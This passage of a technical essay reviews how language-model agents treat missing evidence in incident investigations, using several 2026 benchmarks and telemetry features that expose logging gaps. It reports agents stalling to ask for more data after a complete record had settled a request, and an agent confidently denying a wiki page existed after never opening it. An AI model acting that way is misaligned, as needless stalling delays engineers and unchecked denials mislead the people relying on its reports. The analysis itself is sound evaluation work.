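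Software agents used local rules long before language models. Golden's *Omnipotence Without Omniscience* describes XII, a planner for a software agent that worked on Unix computers. Once such an agent has listed a directory, it knows every file there and can conclude that any other file is absent. Golden reported that this reasoning substantially improved the agent's performance by removing redundant searches. But the conclusion depends on an accurate listing. The same inference would have been wrong on the Mac where the operating system refused access and the diagnostic software recorded an empty result.

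The closed-world rule sets the detection probability in the odds formula to 1. The open-world rule doesn't use a detection probability, so an agent that follows it must answer "unknown" whether a log records 10% of failures or 99%. The local rule lets the agent choose either treatment for each kind of fact. None of the three rules lets an agent conclude that a missing record makes a fault less likely without ruling it out.

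### One missing approval under three rules

Belardinelli, Corradini and Leonesi (2026), in *ClosureBench*, tested whether language models follow these rules when a prompt states them. One of their examples concerns a request to deploy a piece of software:

```
Fact:      Service F passed its unit tests
Rule:      passed unit tests + deployment approval → may deploy
Question:  may Service F deploy to production?
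```

Nothing in the prompt shows whether Service F has approval. To find the correct answer, a checking program first applies the if-then rule to the known facts until nothing new follows. If the permission to deploy were among the results, the answer would be true, and if the prompt contained an explicit statement that Service F may not deploy, the answer would be false. Neither is the case, so the answer depends on how the prompt tells the model to treat missing facts:

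| Assumption | Kinds of fact declared complete | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Open world | None | Unknown |
| Closed world | All | False |
| Local closed world | Deployment approvals and permissions to deploy | False |

Under the local rule, what a missing fact implies depends on which kinds of fact are complete. If only the approvals were complete, we could conclude that Service F has no approval, but not whether it may deploy. The if-then rule gives one way to get permission, and there could be others, such as an emergency exemption. Similarly, a complete record of timeouts can show that checkout had none, but it can't rule out other kinds of failure.

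### How a high score can hide the error

Belardinelli and colleagues wrote 320 scenarios about subjects such as cloud deployment, hospital access and procurement, and posed each one under all three rules, for a total of 960 questions. In 192 scenarios a needed fact is missing, so the answer depends on the rule. The other 128 are controls, where the facts give the same answer under every rule.

Six models answered between 71.18% and 99.86% of the 960 questions correctly. A stricter score counts one of the 192 scenarios as correct only if the model answers it correctly under all three rules. On this score, the range was 18.23% to 99.31%. The last two columns of the table give accuracy under the local rule alone. One covers missing facts of a kind that the prompt declared complete, and the other covers missing facts of a kind that it left open.

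| Model | All questions | All three rules right | Local rule, complete (answer: false) | Local rule, open (answer: unknown) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99.9% | 99.3% | 99.7% | 100% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 95.6% | 78.5% | 56.9% | 100% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 93.6% | 77.4% | 62.2% | 100% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 90.3% | 68.8% | 49.7% | 100% |
| Mistral Small | 80.4% | 27.6% | 31.6% | 31.3% |
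| Llama 4 Scout | 71.2% | 18.2% | 4.5% | 52.4% |

A program that ignores the stated rule and treats every missing fact as false shows how the two scores can differ so much. It answers all 384 control questions correctly. In the other 192 scenarios, it is always right under the closed-world rule, and it is right under the local rule in the 96 scenarios where the missing fact is of a complete kind. That makes 384 + 192 + 96 = 672 correct answers out of 960, or 70%. But the program is always wrong under the open-world rule, so its strict score is 0%. A program that answers "unknown" for every missing fact gets the same two scores.

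Belardinelli and colleagues also report that a fixed baseline scored 90% overall and 0% on the strict measure, but both figures can't be right. A strict score of 0% means at least one wrong answer in each of the 192 scenarios, so the overall score can't exceed 768 out of 960, or 80%. A program could reach 90% by following the open-world and closed-world rules correctly and answering "unknown" for every missing fact under the local rule, but it would then get half of the scenarios completely right.

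Under the local rule, the three models in the middle of the table made errors in only one direction. They never marked a missing fact of an open kind as false, but they marked 38% to 50% of the facts that should have been false as unknown. They did this even though the prompt included the rule that a missing fact of a complete kind is false without an explicit negative statement. Mistral Small and Llama 4 Scout made errors in both directions.

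### From wrong answers to wrong actions

In one extension of the test, the models had to approve a request, deny it or ask for more information. When a complete source had already ruled the request out, the two DeepSeek models and Mistral Medium still asked for more information in 21% to 23% of cases, and Llama 4 Scout did so in 46%. During an incident, an agent with this tendency would delay the engineer unnecessarily by requesting more logs after a complete log had already ruled out a problem with checkout.

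Another extension split the evidence between a source that was complete for certain kinds of fact and one that was only partial. DeepSeek Flash treated facts missing from the partial source as false in 29.7% of cases, and treated facts missing from the complete source as unknown in 4.7%. In the basic test, under the local rule, it had been too cautious instead. It never treated a missing fact as false when the records for that kind of fact could be incomplete, but it answered "unknown" for half of the missing facts whose records were complete. An engineer therefore can't assume that a model that is too cautious in one setting will be too cautious in another. With two sources, DeepSeek Pro and Mistral Medium never treated facts missing from the partial source as false, but they failed to use the complete source in 14% and 29% of cases, respectively.

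The test with two sources also shows that a correct answer can come from faulty reasoning. Mistral Medium answered correctly in 91.6% of cases, but it also named the right source and treated the absence correctly in only 79.3%. For example, an agent might correctly conclude that checkout is healthy but cite a partial log instead of checkout's own complete log, which supports the conclusion. The same reasoning could fail in another incident because a partial log can omit errors.

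The last extension tested whether models could revise a conclusion as they learned more about the records. In each of 100 dialogues, every kind of fact began as open, so the correct answer was "unknown". The researchers then declared every kind complete, which changed the correct answer to "false", and later replaced that declaration with a shorter list of complete kinds. In half of the dialogues, the shorter list still covered the fact in question, so the correct answer was still "false".

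The models almost always changed their answer from unknown to false, but several then wrongly changed it back. Llama 4 Scout dropped the correct answer in 97% of the cases where it should have kept it, Mistral Small in 79%, Mistral Medium in 33% and DeepSeek Flash in 18%. An agent that learns the payment service has lost some of its logs could make the same mistake. It should reopen its conclusion about payment, but it might also abandon a sound conclusion about checkout, whose log was intact.

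### What one near-perfect model shows

Llama 4 Maverick made almost no mistakes in the basic test and none in the one about actions. This suggests that the questions were clear and the answer key was correct, since a model could hardly agree with a faulty key 99.9% of the time. It also shows that an open-weight model from 2025 could follow a stated rule for missing facts. Newer models don't necessarily do this better, since DeepSeek V4 Pro is newer and did worse.

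Llama 4 Maverick averaged only 40.2% in the 2025 test of finding deleted lines, where it was given both versions of each document. The contrast supports treating noticing an absence and interpreting it as separate steps, although the deletion test also used much longer inputs, which may explain part of the difference. An agent built on this model might reason correctly about checkout's absence from a table if the absence were pointed out, but fail to notice it unprompted.

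The near-perfect score is weaker evidence about real investigations. Belardinelli and colleagues generated their questions from templates, and they acknowledge that they did not test natural paraphrases or agents that use tools. They also stated in every prompt which kinds of fact were complete. An empty result from Prometheus includes no such statement, so unless some other record supplies it, an agent has to work out whether the data are complete. None of the six models was a leading closed model, so the scores don't show how the strongest agents would do, even when given the rule.

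### When the agent has to infer the rule

*When Absence Is Evidence* (Min, Edemacu and colleagues, 2026) tests models on this harder task. In one example, the model must decide whether any paper at a conference had a certain phrase in its title. It receives a list of titles, none with the phrase. The answer is no if the list is the official index for the whole conference, but unknown if the same titles are the top 20 results of a keyword search. The answer is also unknown if they are a complete index of the main track only, because the question covers all tracks.

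The test covered three fairly small models (Qwen3.5-9B, Gemma-4-12B and Claude Haiku 4.5). Without special instructions, they answered "no" in 37% to 76% of the cases where the answer was unknown. They answered "unknown" in only 1% to 22% of the cases where the list justified a "no".

The models did worst when only the type of source indicated whether the list was complete. Across several kinds of prompt, they gave the right answer for 82% to 100% of complete lists but for at most 28% of partial ones. They were answering "no" to nearly every question, so their high scores on complete lists are not evidence that they recognised the lists as complete.

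Min and colleagues gave Claude Haiku a definition of the task, told it to reason step by step, and presented the same facts once as a complete list and once as a partial one. When the text stated whether the list was complete, the model answered both versions correctly in every pair. When it had to infer this from the type of source, it answered both correctly in only 15% of pairs, because it often couldn't tell whether the list was complete.

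To find the source of the errors, the researchers had each model write down what the question covered, what the evidence covered and whether the evidence was sufficient. In 45% to 72% of the wrong answers, depending on the model, the first error was in the description of the evidence.

The problem persisted with real documents. Min and colleagues took titles from the published proceedings of language-processing conferences and gave Claude Haiku the same definition and instruction to reason. Claude Haiku answered correctly for all the complete indexes, 98% of the indexes that were complete only within too narrow a scope, and only 28% of the partial lists.

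Models in *ClosureBench*, which states the rule, tended to leave a fact unknown when they should have called it false. This test leaves the rule out, and its models mostly made the opposite error, calling a fact false when it was unknown. The two tests have no models in common, so the missing rule may not be the only cause of the difference. An agent with an empty log search is in a situation closer to this test, where the usual error is a false all-clear. The agent may have even less information, because "Top 20 search results" suggests that titles are missing, while a log labelled `checkout-svc` gives no sign of whether a full queue dropped half of its lines.

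Both tests also simplify the inference by offering only fixed answers. An item's absence from a partial list is still some evidence, and silence from a log that catches 90% of checkout's failures is a good deal of evidence, but the correct answer in these tests is "unknown" in both cases. A model could therefore pass without being able to estimate how much a silent log should lower the probability of a fault.

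Telling a model to be more careful mostly trades one kind of error for another. When Min and colleagues told Qwen to answer "unknown" if in doubt, its unjustified "no" answers fell from 27% to 13%, but its needless "unknown" answers rose from 13% to 31%. Liu, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *When Verification Fails*, found a similar trade-off when Gemini 3.0 Flash had to accept or reject scientific claims. They told it either to accept a claim only if the evidence supported every part (a closed-world rule), or to reject it only if the evidence contradicted it (an open-world rule). Under the closed-world rule, the model rejected more of the false claims but also more of the true ones. Liu and colleagues conclude that the instructions changed how much support the model required, not how well it could tell true claims from false ones. An engineer who tells an agent never to assume that a log is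 complete can therefore expect fewer false all-clears, but also more cases in which the agent fails to rule out a healthy service.

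## Investigations that end before the absence is checked

An agent can interpret every empty result correctly and still reach a false conclusion by ending its search too early. For example, it might search checkout's log for failed payments, find none, and report that no payment failed. The failures may be in the payment service's log, which it never opened. Or it might notice a burst of slow database queries, name the database as the cause and stop. That diagnosis implies that checkout, the gateway and every other component did not cause the problem, although the agent examined none of them.

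### Search coverage

An agent needs to examine certain places before it claims that something is absent. Search coverage is the share of those places it examined.

Suppose a failed payment leaves a record in exactly one of four places, each equally likely: the gateway's log, checkout's log, the payment service's log, and the list of Kubernetes events. An agent that searches only checkout's log has 25% coverage. If 200 of 1,000 investigations involve a failed payment, the agent finds the record in 50 of them. It answers "no payment failed" in the other 950 investigations and is right in 800 of those.

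The agent's answer in those 800 investigations is correct but unjustified, because it had the same evidence, one empty log, in the 150 investigations where it was wrong. Its "no" therefore has a 15.8% chance of being false. Searching a second place would lower this to 11.1% and a third to 5.9%, so an engineer who wants the risk below 5% needs the agent to search all four.

Grading only final answers barely reveals the problem. The agent that opens one log is right in 850 of the 1,000 investigations, and an agent that opens no logs and always answers "no" is right in 800.

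Coverage is a cruder measure than detection probability because it counts all places equally. If the gateway's log records 90% of failures and the other three places share the remaining 10%, an agent that reads only the gateway's log has 25% coverage and a 2.4% chance of a false "no". An agent that reads the other three has 75% coverage and an 18.4% chance of a false "no". Coverage can also include a place the agent searched with a misspelled query. Low coverage is a good reason to doubt a "no", but high coverage is weaker evidence that the "no" is correct.

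### Thirty-nine questions about missing documents

*GroundEval* (Flynt, 2026) scores agents partly on search coverage. In its Silence track, agents must determine whether something happened that should have left a document, such as a postmortem (a written review of an incident). The documents belong to an artificial company with 72 people and nine systems, including chat, email and a wiki. A simulator generated 22,530 events over 60 days, so the right answers are known.

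To build the questions, Flynt specified pairs of events, such as an incident and the postmortem that should follow it. Each specification gives the longest allowed delay, the identifier both events should share, and the systems where the second event would appear. A program then looks for incidents with no matching postmortem. For each one, it records the documents an agent should check before concluding that nobody wrote a postmortem. The track also includes questions about documents that do exist, so an agent can't score well by always answering "no".

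The score combines the answer with the search path, which the program reads from the record of the agent's tool calls:

```
score  =  0.3 × answer score  +  0.7 × path score
```

An agent that guesses correctly with a path score of 0 gets 0.3, while one that searches perfectly but answers wrongly gets 0.7. This scoring makes sense for measuring how well agents search, but an engineer who has to act on the answer might prefer the agent that guessed correctly.

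Flynt put 39 Silence questions to one model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. With search tools, the model had an answer score of 0.359 and a path score of 0.421, for a combined score of 0.403. Without any tools, its answer score was 0.487, which Flynt describes as close to chance. If each answer counted as either right or wrong, the model got 14 right with tools and 19 without. That difference could easily be due to chance, so the test doesn't show that searching made the model worse, but searching brought no visible benefit. An incomplete search could do harm by turning a guess into a confident "no", but the published scores don't separate false denials from other mistakes.

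Such a denial can look convincing when it cites real sources. In one case, an agent was asked whether anyone had created a wiki page involving an employee called Jamie on 2 March 2026. The page existed and was among the eleven items on the list of places to check, but the agent never opened it. It answered that Jamie had created no page that day and that a colleague, Sam, had created the relevant one, citing a real meeting and a different wiki page.

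Flynt gave two other models the question and this answer and asked them to grade the answer. Kimi-K2.6 gave it 0.90 and ChatGPT-5.5 gave it 0.85. Kimi praised the agent for having checked "all Confluence activity on that date" (Confluence is the wiki). The program scored the answer 0 and the search path 0.273, for a combined score of 0.191. Flynt also reports zero search coverage, which is hard to reconcile with that path score. The path score equals 3/11, which an agent would get for opening three of the eleven items.

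The two graders saw only the agent's prose, not a record of its searches, so they could not have noticed the unopened page. The case shows that a written answer is a poor guide to what an agent checked. It is weak evidence of how well a model would grade the same answer if it also had the tool calls and the list of eleven items.

The Silence results come from one model's answers about one synthetic company, and Flynt created both the test and the simulator, so we cannot use them to estimate how often agents stop too early in real investigations. The method also requires somebody who knows where the evidence would be. To use it on a real system, an engineer runs an agent, has the software draft a list of required checks from what the agent did, and then corrects the draft. Flynt warns that the draft leaves out any system the agent had no occasion to visit. If the agent never opens the payment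 service's log, the draft will not list that log, and the coverage score will look perfect unless the engineer notices the omission.

### Correct diagnoses with missing checks

In *Cloud-OpsBench*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) use operational telemetry in a larger test of whether agents finish their investigations. They caused 57 types of fault in two Kubernetes demonstration systems, a shop with 11 services and a train-ticket site with 41. After confirming that a fault had taken effect, they ran twelve diagnostic tools and saved the output, an average of 599 responses per case for the shop and 1,708 for the ticket site. An agent that calls a tool receives the saved response, so every agent investigates the same incident. The current version has 754 cases.

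For each case, annotators listed the facts that would establish the cause. In one case, nobody could reach the shop's currency service. Kubernetes sends requests for a service to the running copies whose labels match a rule called a selector. Here the selector required the label `env=production`, which the running copies lacked, so the list of matching copies (the endpoint set) was empty. To complete the evidence, an agent had to see the empty list and then either compare the selector with the copies' labels or read a configuration file that contained both. Extra queries did not count against the agent.

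A diagnosis is correct if it names both the faulty component and the type of fault. This table compares how often that happened with how often the agent collected all the required evidence:

| Model and setup | Shop: correct | Shop: evidence complete | Ticket site: correct | Ticket site: evidence complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, basic loop | 68% | 39% | 68% | 40% |
| GLM-5.1, basic loop | 78% | 65% | 53% | 35% |
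| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, basic loop | 73% | 57% | 63% | 51% |
| Qwen3-8B, basic loop | 21% | 19% | 26% | 26% |
| GLM-5.1, basic loop, up to 50 tool calls | 81% | 68% | 55% | 38% |
| GLM-5.1 in Codex, up to 50 tool calls | 86% | 83% | 67% | 81% |

The tests in the top four rows allowed at most 20 steps. The eleven models tested this way averaged 59% correct diagnoses for the shop and 49% for the ticket site. None of the eleven is among today's leading closed models, so the strongest current agents may do better.

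GPT-5 gave a correct diagnosis with incomplete evidence in 33.1% of the shop cases and 29.4% of the ticket site cases. Such diagnoses made up about half of its correct diagnoses in the shop cases. It usually stopped early, after an average of 5.6 steps in the shop cases. It had complete evidence but gave a wrong diagnosis in under 4% of its cases on either system.

Wang and colleagues read 100 investigations that had reached the correct diagnosis without the required evidence, to see whether the agent had proved the cause in a way the annotators had overlooked. It had done so in only five. In 73, the agent stopped at a telltale error message and never looked at the setting or component behind it. In the other 22, it guessed although its evidence still fitted more than one fault.

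An engineer might reasonably not mind the 73, because the message pointed to the right fault and checking further would have taken time. The 22 are more worrying, because the agent had not ruled out the other explanations and the same guess could be wrong next time. In one case, a shop service's 90th-percentile latency (response time) had risen from about 2 milliseconds to 4 seconds. The agent searched the service's error log, found nothing relevant, and correctly blamed an artificial delay in the code without opening the code to check. The code contained a three-second pause, which would not log an error, but a network delay could also slow a service without logging one.

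More steps do not guarantee a more complete search. Qwen3-8B averaged nearly 16 steps on the shop but completed the evidence in only 19% of cases. Exact repeats of earlier calls made up 45% of its tool calls, and repeating a query on saved data can't reveal anything new. The program around the model made a larger difference. In Codex, a harness designed for writing software, GLM-5.1 completed the evidence in 81% of ticket-site cases, compared with 38% in the basic loop with the same limit on tool calls. It made about 17 calls per case in Codex and 10 in the basic loop. In OpenCode, another coding harness, it made about 22 and completed the evidence in 71%.

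### Absences that are symptoms

Some agents in *Cloud-OpsBench* found an absence that was decisive evidence and ignored it. Wang and colleagues read a selection of failed investigations and describe agents that treated an empty endpoint set, an absent pod (a running copy of a service) or missing logs from a failed component as no evidence. They did not count how often this happened.

A healthy checkout service in Kubernetes has at least one running pod and at least one endpoint. If either is missing, the likelihood ratio in the odds formula is far above 1, as it is when a report due every minute doesn't arrive. An agent that looks only for error messages will miss this, because a pod that doesn't exist writes none. It may search the missing pod's log, get zero rows, and move on to a service with more log entries.

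This mistake also makes agents stop investigating too early. An empty endpoint set should prompt an agent to check, for example, whether any copies are running and whether their labels match the selector, but an agent that takes the empty set as "nothing found" has no reason to do so.

An agent can also create a false symptom. In some failed investigations, the agent tested a service's connection on the wrong port (the numbered channel on which a program accepts requests). The connection failed, as it would have on a healthy system, and the agent could then treat the failure as evidence of the fault. One more query to find the port the service actually used would have exposed the mistake.

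### Stopping at the first anomaly

The agent supplied with the OpenRCA incidents writes its own code to search the data. Gopal and Krishnan observed in their runs that it often leaves files unread and tends to choose the first anomaly it detects, but they give no count. Their formal audit examined their own agent, not this one, and their agent receives a list of anomalies that a program has already extracted.

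In each of 70 cases, a second agent running on the same model as the first received the correct answer and looked for evidence that led to it. The first agent had named the wrong component in 37 cases, and the second found evidence for the right one in 36 of them. The first agent had named the wrong type of fault in 54 cases, and the second found evidence for the right type in 46. By this measure, most of the first agent's errors came from failing to use available evidence.

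Hindsight makes these figures too optimistic. A model that knows the answer can often find some anomaly to support it, even if the data would have supported another answer equally well. Gopal and Krishnan acknowledge this and treat their count of cases with missing evidence as a minimum. Two engineers checked a sample of 30 judgements and mostly agreed with the judgements, but they also knew the answers.

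In one case, an agent dismissed a possible cause without weighing evidence it had already noticed. It had listed the shop's shipping service as a candidate and described the service's disk reads as "very large". It then rejected the service in one line because its problems began later than checkout's, and blamed checkout. The shipping service had 8,338 disk reads at the start of its fault, about 19 times as many as checkout. The agent had printed only checkout's number, so it never compared the two.

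The agent's instructions encouraged this mistake by telling it to prefer the candidate whose anomalies began earliest. When Gopal and Krishnan deleted that rule and changed nothing else, the number of fully solved cases rose from 11 to 19 out of 78, and the share of predicted start times that fell on the edge of the half-hour window dropped from 53% to 15%. These results come from a single run, and they do not claim statistical significance.

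The first anomaly in a window may often belong to an earlier fault. In the 70 audited cases, the median time between one deliberately introduced fault and the next was 26.6 minutes, which is shorter than the window. An agent that stops at the first anomaly may therefore be diagnosing the previous incident. Real incidents rarely occur so close together, so stopping at the first anomaly may do less harm outside this dataset.

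More searching would not have fixed most of the errors in another OpenRCA study. *EviRCA* (Wang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) also used a program to extract the anomalies, then gave a model a fixed set of tools for inspecting them. The system solved 40.6% of cases with one model and 43.9% with another, while no baseline using the same models solved more than 15.2%. Among its failures on cases with a single fault, the extracted evidence lacked the faulty component in only 22.5%. In 35%, the evidence included the faulty component, but the model chose another that had a stronger anomaly because of the fault.

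The share was much higher than average in one of the three OpenRCA systems, an online shop, where the program had left out the true component in 89.6% of the failed cases with a network fault. In those cases, a model that reads only the extracted anomalies could inspect every item on the list and still see no data from the true component.

In the telecom system, an agent may need to check a suspect's neighbours as well as the suspect itself. A faulty machine's own metrics may show little or nothing while the pods running on it slow down, so an agent that checked only the machine's metrics could wrongly clear it. EviRCA has a step that adds a machine to the list of suspects when several of its pods slow down together. Without that step, the share of telecom cases solved fell from 62.7% to 25.4%.

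### Which reasoning failures go with wrong answers

*Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (Riddell, Riddell and colleagues, 2026) tries to separate bad reasoning from bad searching. A program turned the telemetry into alerts, and six open models had to explain them, sometimes with tools for exploring a map of the system. The researchers used 170 outputs to draw up a list of 16 kinds of reasoning failure, then had GPT-5 look for them in 3,073 investigations.

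Four kinds of reasoning failure were associated with the largest drops in accuracy: fixing on one explanation too early, repeating steps without progress, choosing evidence arbitrarily, and keeping a belief that later evidence had contradicted. When any one of these was present, a correct diagnosis was at least 45% less likely than when it was absent. This is consistent with the idea that stopping at the first anomaly causes wrong answers, but it doesn't prove it, because a difficult case could cause both the bad reasoning and the wrong answer.

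The list includes inventing an alert, but it has no separate entry for claiming that something is absent without checking. The design gave the agents few opportunities to make such claims. They received alerts instead of searching raw logs, so a component that had gone quiet without triggering an alert was not mentioned.

One small model in the study, Qwen 3 (4B), used its tools to explore the map of the system in only 23.4% of its investigations under one setup, compared with an average of about 94.5% for the others. It still had to describe how the fault had spread, and only about 1% of the routes in its top-ranked answers were possible according to the map. All six models in the study are small or old by current standards, so these rates are poor estimates for current agents.

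### Whether these benchmarks test reasoning from absence

As in the test by Bi and colleagues, every case in OpenRCA and *Cloud-OpsBench* contains a fault, and OpenRCA also gives the agent the number of faults. The prior probability that something went wrong is therefore 100%, and absence of evidence cannot lower it. An agent may still use absence of evidence to shift suspicion from one component to another, but it never has to decide whether the customers' complaints have any cause in the system.

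Researchers also exclude many cases in which missing evidence could mislead an agent. Wang, Yu and colleagues planned 800 faults and rejected 46 because they did not produce stable or diagnosable symptoms. They also kept a case only if their tools could reveal every fact on its evidence list. Bi and colleagues discarded cases in which they could find no evidence of the fault. These choices are sensible for a test of diagnosis, since a case without evidence has no fair answer. But because they exclude faults that leave no trace, an agent can do well on the benchmark while assuming that every fault leaves one.

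Even within this selection, agents do much worse when the signs are indirect. The hardest ticket-site cases in *Cloud-OpsBench* include network delays and overloaded processors, where all the pods can appear healthy. GPT-5 solved 88% of the easy ticket-site cases and none of the hard ones. The best of the eleven models solved 29% of the hard ones.

Some of OpenRCA's labelled causes may not be recoverable from its data. Traversal's *OpenRCA Isn’t Root Cause Analysis* describes a case in which the labelled cause is high memory use on a database from 14:57 onwards, but the database's memory was about 98% full before, during and after that time. The flat line is equally likely with or without the fault, so it isn't evidence for or against it. In another case, 13 components showed anomalies, and the labelled one had fewer anomalies than many of the others.

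Traversal sells a root cause analysis product and argues that benchmarks overlook its strengths, so it has an interest in finding fault with them. It describes three cases out of 335 and does not estimate how many of the others are like them. Its evidence that nobody could solve the database case is also incomplete, because a fault that is invisible in one metric may show up elsewhere. EviRCA's program has a special category for metrics that stay near their maximum all day, and looks for signs of those faults in other records. For example, a memory shortage in some systems produces a burst of log messages about clearing unused memory.

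If a cause can't be recovered from the data, the scoring rewards the wrong behaviour. An agent that examines everything and reports that the data are inconclusive scores zero, while one that guesses the right component from the list scores a point. A benchmark can test whether agents recognise cases with no unique answer only if it includes such cases deliberately.

*Cloud-OpsBench* grades the investigation as well as the answer, but its evidence lists require direct observation of the faulty setting or component. An agent that reaches the right answer by eliminating the alternatives therefore gets only partial credit for its evidence. Wang, Yu and colleagues defend this requirement by arguing that engineers should see the fault itself before they repair anything. That is a good rule for repairs, but the benchmark therefore gives no credit for the inference an engineer makes when ruling out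 a component because a complete log shows no sign of a fault there.

If an agent makes a query whose response the researchers did not save, the tool may return an error or an empty result. An empty result can therefore mean either that the system had no matching data or that the benchmark had no saved response. It is sensible for an agent to distrust an empty result, but it can't check by repeating the query, which always returns the same response.

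*GroundEval* comes closest to testing reasoning from absence, because some of the documents its questions refer to don't exist, and the agent has to search before it can justify saying so. But its 39 questions concern office documents, and its simulator has a complete record of what happened. A comparable test for telemetry could replay the same ten minutes of checkout's operation with and without a fault, and with complete and incomplete logs. When checkout was healthy, an agent would have to conclude that there was no fault if the log was complete, and withhold judgment if it wasn't.

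## Telemetry that reports its own gaps

An agent that has searched every relevant log still needs to know whether an empty one means the service was quiet or the recording system was broken. OpenTelemetry's *When Missing Telemetry Is the Signal* (2026) describes how similar the two can look. Events pass from a service through a processing stage into storage, and one of these transfers silently drops some of them. Every service stays up and error rates stay low, so the dashboard looks normal. To tell the difference, an agent needs records that show whether the recording system itself was working.

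### Sequence numbers, drop counters and heartbeats

The simplest such record is a sequence number. If the checkout service numbers its log lines, and the log store has lines 4,001 to 4,180 and 4,231 to 4,280, an agent can tell that 50 lines are missing and roughly when the service wrote them. But the stored numbers end at 4,280 whether the service wrote nothing more or wrote 20 more lines and crashed before sending them. Sequence numbers therefore reveal lines missing from the middle of a log, but not lines missing from the end or events the service never recorded.

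A drop counter counts the records that a program has discarded. OpenTelemetry's *Internal telemetry* lists the counters that its collector publishes, including those for records accepted, refused, sent, and not added to the outgoing queue because of a failure. Suppose the collector accepted 60,000 log lines between 10:00 and 10:10, and 3,000 of them failed to enter the queue. If the losses were spread evenly, a single error line from checkout had a 95% chance of getting through. If all 3,000 were lost in one minute, when the collector was handling about 6,000 lines, a line from that minute had only about a 50% chance. The agent should therefore check when the counter rose, not just its total.

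These counters are easy to misread. A failed delivery isn't necessarily a loss, because the collector may retry and succeed. The collector may also send fewer records than it accepted without losing any, since filters and sampling remove some on purpose and others may still be in the queue. OpenTelemetry warns that a successful delivery does not prove that the store kept the record or that a query can find it. Some of the collector's components may not publish these counters, and the counters don't include records that checkout dropped before the collector received them.

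The counters can also be lost with the data they describe. If the network fails and the collector sends its own metrics over the same network, the agent gets neither the logs nor the count of lost logs. A missing drop count, unlike a count of zero, is not evidence that the collector lost nothing. OpenTelemetry recommends sending the collector's metrics by a separate route where possible, and checking that they keep arriving.

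If the sampling rule is recorded, an agent can estimate how many messages a program wrote from the number that were kept. For example, the collector by default keeps only the first ten messages of its own log in each ten-second period, and every hundredth after that. If one such period contains 20 copies of a warning and nothing else, the collector produced between 1,010 and 1,109 of them. The configuration file may have changed since the incident, so it is safer to store the sampling rate with the records.

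OpenTelemetry is also developing a metric to count spans that have started but not ended. It could reveal requests that hang, but it leaves out spans that the sampler has dropped. With 1% sampling, 40 hanging requests would usually raise the count by one or not at all.

A heartbeat is a short message that a program sends at regular intervals even when it has nothing else to report. A crashed service stops sending heartbeats, so their absence can reveal that the end of its telemetry is missing, which sequence numbers can't. Heartbeats are worse at catching brief or partial failures. If checkout sends a heartbeat once a minute, a 20-second break in the connection has a two in three chance of falling between heartbeats. The heartbeat may also continue while the part of checkout that charges cards is frozen.

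Prometheus provides a similar signal without any work by the service's programmers. Each time it scrapes a copy of a service, it records a 1 in a series called `up` if the scrape succeeded and a 0 if it failed. If `up` was 1 throughout the ten minutes, checkout was answering requests for its metrics, though it may still have been unable to take payments. Another series records the number of values in each scrape. A fall from 800 to 300 after an update suggests that part of the code has stopped reporting. Prometheus writes these series only for copies it tries to scrape, so a copy missing from its list has no `up` value, rather than a 0.

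### Alerts without data

Agents often start from alerts, and an alert's state may depend on how it is set to treat missing data. CloudWatch, the monitoring service in Amazon Web Services (AWS), has three alarm states: OK, ALARM and INSUFFICIENT_DATA. AWS's *Configuring how CloudWatch alarms treat missing data* describes four settings and shows how they affect an alarm that normally goes off after three bad values in a row. In the table, 0 is a normal value, X is a bad one and – is a missing one, with the newest on the right.

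| Last five values | Treat as missing (default) | Ignore | Treat as bad | Treat as good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| – – – – – | INSUFFICIENT_DATA | State unchanged | ALARM | OK |
| 0 – – – – | OK | OK | OK | OK |
| – – X – – | ALARM | State unchanged | ALARM | OK |

In the second row, a single old value keeps the alarm at OK under every setting. If values are due every five minutes, the service could have sent nothing for about 20 minutes.

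AWS recommends treating missing values as good for metrics that exist only when an error occurs, since missing data is normal for them. AWS re:Post's *Understanding CloudWatch Alarm Evaluation* recommends treating missing values as bad for heartbeats. Both recommendations are sensible, but an error alarm that treats missing values as good will return to OK after the checkout service crashes, because a crashed service reports no errors. An agent can't interpret that OK without reading the setting or finding a heartbeat.

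One CloudWatch alarm can also watch many series, such as one for each copy of checkout. If one series disappears while others continue, its state becomes OK whatever the setting, and the alarm's explanation reads "No data was returned for this contributor".

Grafana separates empty query results from failed queries, which some of the tools described earlier merged. According to Grafana's *No Data and Error states*, an alert goes to No Data if its query succeeds but returns nothing, and to Error if the query fails or times out. By default, each state triggers a separate alert. Operators can turn this off by mapping either state to Normal or keeping the last state. When they choose Normal, Grafana's notifications include the usual fields where possible but show -1 in place of the measured value, which an agent could mistake for a reading.

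A partial loss is harder to spot. If one copy of checkout triggers an alert for slow responses and then crashes, its series vanishes while the others continue. Grafana keeps the alert in its last state for two evaluations, then changes it to Normal and sends a notice that the problem is resolved. The notice carries a `MissingSeries` annotation, and an agent that doesn't read it will mistake the crash for a recovery. Grafana is designed this way because copies of a service start and stop all day in large systems, and an alert for each one that stopped would make the important alerts hard to find. According to Grafana's *Stale alert instances*, two evaluations is the default, and operators can change it.

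Prometheus alerts don't fire when a query returns nothing. The `absent_over_time` function can detect that a whole metric is missing, but not which of its series stopped reporting. Grafana suggests listing the series that reported in the past 24 hours but not in the past ten minutes. This finds, for example, a copy of the checkout service that disappeared this morning. The copy drops off the list after a day, and a service that never reported never appears on it.

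### Chained and signed records

With counters and heartbeats, the agent has to work out whether a log is complete for the period it searched. CloudTrail, which logs activity in an AWS account, has an optional feature that makes this easier. AWS's *CloudTrail digest file structure* explains that it produces a digest every hour that lists the log files delivered in that hour and a hash of each. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file's contents, so changing the file changes the hash. CloudTrail signs each digest and includes the signature of the previous one, so deleting a digest breaks the chain of signatures.

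CloudTrail delivers a digest even for an hour with no activity, which lets an agent distinguish an empty hour from a missing one. AWS's *Validating CloudTrail log file integrity* says a customer can then "assert positively that no log files were delivered" in a given period. This doesn't establish that nothing happened in the account during that period. Digests group log files by delivery time, so an action at 14:58 may appear only in the next hour's digest. After a delivery problem, AWS may send the missing digests late and out of order, and the digest chain can look broken until they arrive.

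He and Yu (2026), in *Agent-Native Telemetry*, a paper from August, extend this approach to telemetry in general and have a program give the agent a verdict on each range it searches. Their Agent Telemetry Protocol works as follows:

1. A recording library in checkout numbers each record and groups the records into batches, by default of 256. When checkout restarts, the library begins a new series of numbers with a new label.
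2. The library adds a hash of the previous batch to each new batch and signs the result with a secret key. It keeps a copy until the collector confirms receipt.
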